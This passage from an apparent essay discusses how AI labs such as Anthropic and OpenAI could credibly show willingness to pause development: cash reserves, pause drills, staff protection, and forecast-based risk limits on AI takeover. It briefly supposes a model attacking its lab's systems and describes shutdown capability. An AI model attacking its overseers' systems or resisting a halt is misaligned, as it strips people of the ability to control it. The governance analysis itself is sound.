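A lab that expected a long pause would prepare its finances. It could hold a cash reserve and negotiate the right to suspend its orders for chips and data centres during a safety halt without breaking its contracts. Suppliers would charge for that right, and if they added 2% to Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments, it would cost about $18 billion. A lab that might use the right could think this worthwhile, but a lab that would never pause would be wasting its money, which is the difference in cost that Spence's theory requires.

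In 2023 Anthropic promised to arrange its finances to support a pause, but it later dropped the promise, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced terms for a safety halt in its big computing contracts. The founders' voting control would help Anthropic resist shareholders during a pause, but the company would still have to pay for its data centres. Flexible contracts could mislead outsiders about a lab's willingness to pause, because the lab might want them in case demand for its products fell. A clause that applied only to safety halts would be clearer evidence.

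Drills are less disruptive than an actual pause. A lab can practise stopping its largest run, have outsiders time how long it takes, and publish the result. OpenAI already has a system that can halt its research models within 35 seconds. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for exercises that included a training pause.

A successful drill shows that a lab can stop, but not that it is willing to. Even a racing lab wants to be able to shut down a model that is attacking the lab's systems. Few companies would plan in detail for a pause they never meant to make, so a drill would reveal more about willingness if it included the executives, who would have to decide what to tell customers, how to pay suppliers and which staff to reassign during a six-month halt.

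### Protection for staff who object

Employees may be the first to know that a lab has ignored its own trigger or restarted too early. A lab can protect them by giving them a confidential way to reach the board and outside evaluators and promising not to punish them for using it. OpenAI's framework lets staff report suspected violations. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors' interviews with employees might be enough to enforce a limit on computing if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

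A company can have good reasons to punish even well-intentioned leaks, since details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But OpenAI has promised to admit embedded evaluators, who will learn much less if employees fear being fired for talking to them. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone outside the company review any dismissal that involves a conversation with them.

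Anthropic has tolerated some strong public criticism from its own staff. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with a colleague who had resigned over the company's conduct. That is encouraging, but a harder test would be how the company treated an employee who revealed that it had secretly broken a promise to pause.

### From accidents to forecasts

If a lab pauses after an incident, that is only weak evidence that it would pause because of a forecast. After an incident, outsiders expect the company to respond, and the pause can end when engineers have fixed the fault. To pause because of a forecast, managers have to give up a lead over something that may never happen, and nobody can tell them when the danger will be over.

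Anthropic's November delay is closer to the second kind, because Amodei denied in the passage StanislavKrym quotes that any incident caused it. If you think willing labs were three times as likely as unwilling ones to make such a delay, the delay should raise a 20% belief to about 43%. That is a bigger change than the short pause in the example produced, but far smaller than the one from the binding step, because Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

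The delay may also matter less than it seems. Lifland's group estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to improve the next one would have a larger effect if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The group's median estimate is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

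Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls even that promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely powerful AI. In that case, six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment, although Amodei hopes to "formalize" the company's voluntary steps over time. If Anthropic made the wait a rule enforced by an outside body, it would be much stronger evidence of willingness to pause.

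A lab could also commit to pausing if the forecast risk from its work exceeded a set limit. AI Futures Project suggests that independent assessors estimate the risk each company will create over a coming period, and that the government set a maximum. In its example, the maximum for each company is an average risk of irreversible AI takeover of roughly 1% a month. The group calls this "enormously high" and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A lab could adopt such a limit voluntarily, but it would have to accept the assessors' estimates even when it thought they were wrong.

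Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed safe AI was possible also depends on a forecast. He could make the promise testable by naming the level of risk at which Anthropic would stop and letting someone outside the company estimate that risk.
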